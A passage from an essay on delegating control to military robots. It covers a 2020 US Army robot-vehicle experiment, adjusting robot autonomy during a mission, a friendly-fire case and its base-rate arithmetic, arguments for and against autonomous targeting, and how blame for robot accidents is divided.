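An early US Army experiment suggests how many people such control takes. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles operated a platoon of four robots built on old M113 personnel carriers. Each robot needed two soldiers in the back of a Bradley, one to drive it and one to work its sensors and weapon. The four robots therefore needed eight operators, and each Bradley had two more soldiers as crew. This arrangement moved people out of the leading vehicles but saved little labour.

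The operators also had to stay within radio range of the robots. In dense forest, that would leave the control vehicles within reach of many anti-tank missiles.

By the six factors, driving is a better job to delegate than shooting. Software that could drive between two covered positions would halve the number of operators and still leave one person responsible for each gun. Giving the guns to software and keeping the drivers would free just as many soldiers, but it would delegate the decision to fire, which nobody can reverse. The experiment cannot show how either arrangement would work in battle, because nobody was shooting at the robots or seriously trying to jam them.

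### Changing the amount of control during a mission

A robot scout may start on an empty ridge and end in a village, so a level of control that was right at the start can be wrong an hour later. Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi made a similar point about human forces in *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017). They objected to treating decentralised command as best in all conditions, and proposed "flexive command", in which control moves up to senior commanders or down to subordinates as conditions change.

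Changing the level of control during a mission is in one respect easier with robots than with people. A lieutenant who has been making her own decisions all morning may resent having to ask permission in the afternoon, and may be slower to use her initiative the next day. A robot doesn't react this way, so the operator can send a single message to switch it from acting alone to asking permission.

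The switch creates two problems. First, the link may have failed just when the commander wants closer control. To prepare for this, she can decide before the robot leaves how much freedom it will have at particular places and times. For example, it could choose its own path on the ridge but have to ask before entering the village, and wait outside if it gets no answer. Second, people lose track of which setting is in force, as happened before the second Patriot accident. This will happen more often with robots that have more settings.

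To lessen both dangers, the robot should automatically reduce its own freedom when it reaches a set place, detects people or loses its link, and should regain it only when a named person orders it to. The operator's screen should always show the current setting. A unit can practise two or three settings per robot, but probably not ten. Hill and Niemi's argument therefore supports planned changes in control well, but gives weaker support to changes a commander makes whenever she feels uneasy.

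### Should a person decide each shot in ground combat?

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. His men were twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

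Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that software which combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have prevented his mistake, but he wants it to inform the person who decides, not make the decision. He accepts that lethal autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. On a ruined street, though, a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, and Ramos argues that AI can calculate probabilities there but cannot judge.

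Clutter matters so much because software with the same accuracy will have a larger share of wrong targets where fewer of the people are fighters. Suppose a robot's software recognises 95 percent of enemy fighters and mistakes 2 percent of other people for fighters. On open ground near the front, where 900 of the 1,000 people it scans are fighters, it flags 855 fighters and 2 others, so about one flag in 430 is wrong. On a street where only 20 of 1,000 people are fighters, it flags 19 fighters and about 20 others, so about half of the people it would shoot are not fighters.

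The calculation supports Ramos's contrast between environments without relying on his claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace a person there. That claim is a prediction about all future machines, and AI has recently done many things that people expected to be much harder for it. The calculation also applies to people, since a tired soldier who mistakes 2 percent of bystanders for fighters will make as many errors as a machine with the same error rate. A simple environment is also not enough to make a weapon safe, since Patriot made both of its mistakes in the sky.

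#### The case for wider delegation

Ramos's own story can be used to argue against him. He had air support, good communications, elite soldiers and several sources that agreed, and he still got it wrong. If tests one day show that a machine makes fewer such mistakes than people, an army that keeps the decision with people will wound more of its own soldiers and kill more civilians. Supporters of wider delegation argue that armies would then have a duty to use the machine. The subtitle of *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* suggests "meaningful human certification" instead of control, meaning that people would decide whether a weapon is good enough before anyone uses it.

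*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, reports a more modest version of the argument. On this view, even a weapon with a limited ability to tell people apart might reduce harm, while human commanders remain responsible for judging whether an attack is proportionate. A robot has no life to protect, so it could wait for more certainty before firing than a frightened soldier would.

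The argument has merit, but it depends on a comparison that would be very hard to carry out. The robots and the soldiers would have to operate in the same streets, against an enemy trying to deceive them. An average error rate also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose soldiers misidentify 5 people in 100 and the robots 2. If the enemy discovers a disguise that fools the software every time, all the robots that run it will make the same mistake on the same day, while some of the soldiers will notice something odd. The directive addresses part of this danger by requiring testers to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly.

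For now, the evidence supports different levels of control in different places. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water can reasonably fire by itself under supervision, because there is little clutter, a person has no time to approve each shot, and such guns have been used for decades. A person should approve each target for a machine gun that covers a street, where there is more clutter and the gun's reliability is less tested. The difficult cases lie between these, such as a gun that guards a minefield at night where no civilian has been for months. A commander might reasonably allow that gun more autonomy, but only in a small area, for a short time, and after a fresh check that the ground is empty. Requiring approval has a drawback even on the street, because some soldiers will die while the robot waits for it.

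### Who answers when a delegated task goes wrong

The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and obey the laws of war. The department's principles also hold its personnel responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. These rules place responsibility on people but do not divide it among them. The division depends on who could have prevented the harm.

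Suppose the supply robot runs over a sleeping soldier. An investigation might reach any of these findings:

| Finding | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The commander sent the robot through an area where she knew soldiers were sleeping | The commander |
| The robot sent a clear warning in time, and an operator with nothing else to do ignored it | The operator |
| The operator had ten robots and could not have read the warning in time | Whoever gave him ten robots |
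| The platoon had moved, and nobody updated the map | The person responsible for the map |
| The brakes failed in a way that ordinary tests would have revealed | The people who tested and certified the robot, and possibly the manufacturer |

The commander answers for the result in every row because she sent the robot. She has to explain what happened, help the injured man and change the orders, even when she is not to blame. Punishing her for faulty brakes that experts had certified would be unfair and would make the next commander refuse robots that save lives. But she cannot escape blame by pointing to the software if she used the robot in conditions where the army had not tested it.

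An accident can happen even when nobody has been careless. A robot may have passed 3,000 test runs, with a correct map and an alert operator, and still fail to detect a soldier hidden by an unlucky combination of dust and shadow. Armies already have accidents like this with trucks. After such an accident, the army as a whole owes compensation and a better robot, but no individual deserves punishment.

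Some philosophers see a deeper gap with weapons. After the shooting in 2009, Ramos immediately told his commander that it had been his decision and his responsibility. A commander whose robot had picked the target by itself could say that she had sent it, chosen the area and accepted the risk, but no one, including her, could say they had decided to shoot those particular people. Better sensors will not settle the disagreement over whether this matters morally if the robot makes fewer mistakes.

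Requiring a person to approve each shot closes the responsibility gap only if the person makes a real decision. An operator who gets a blurred picture and two seconds to press a button will be blamed for the shot without having had much control over it. If an army wants the operator to answer for the shot, it has to provide a clear picture, enough time to question it, and the right to refuse.
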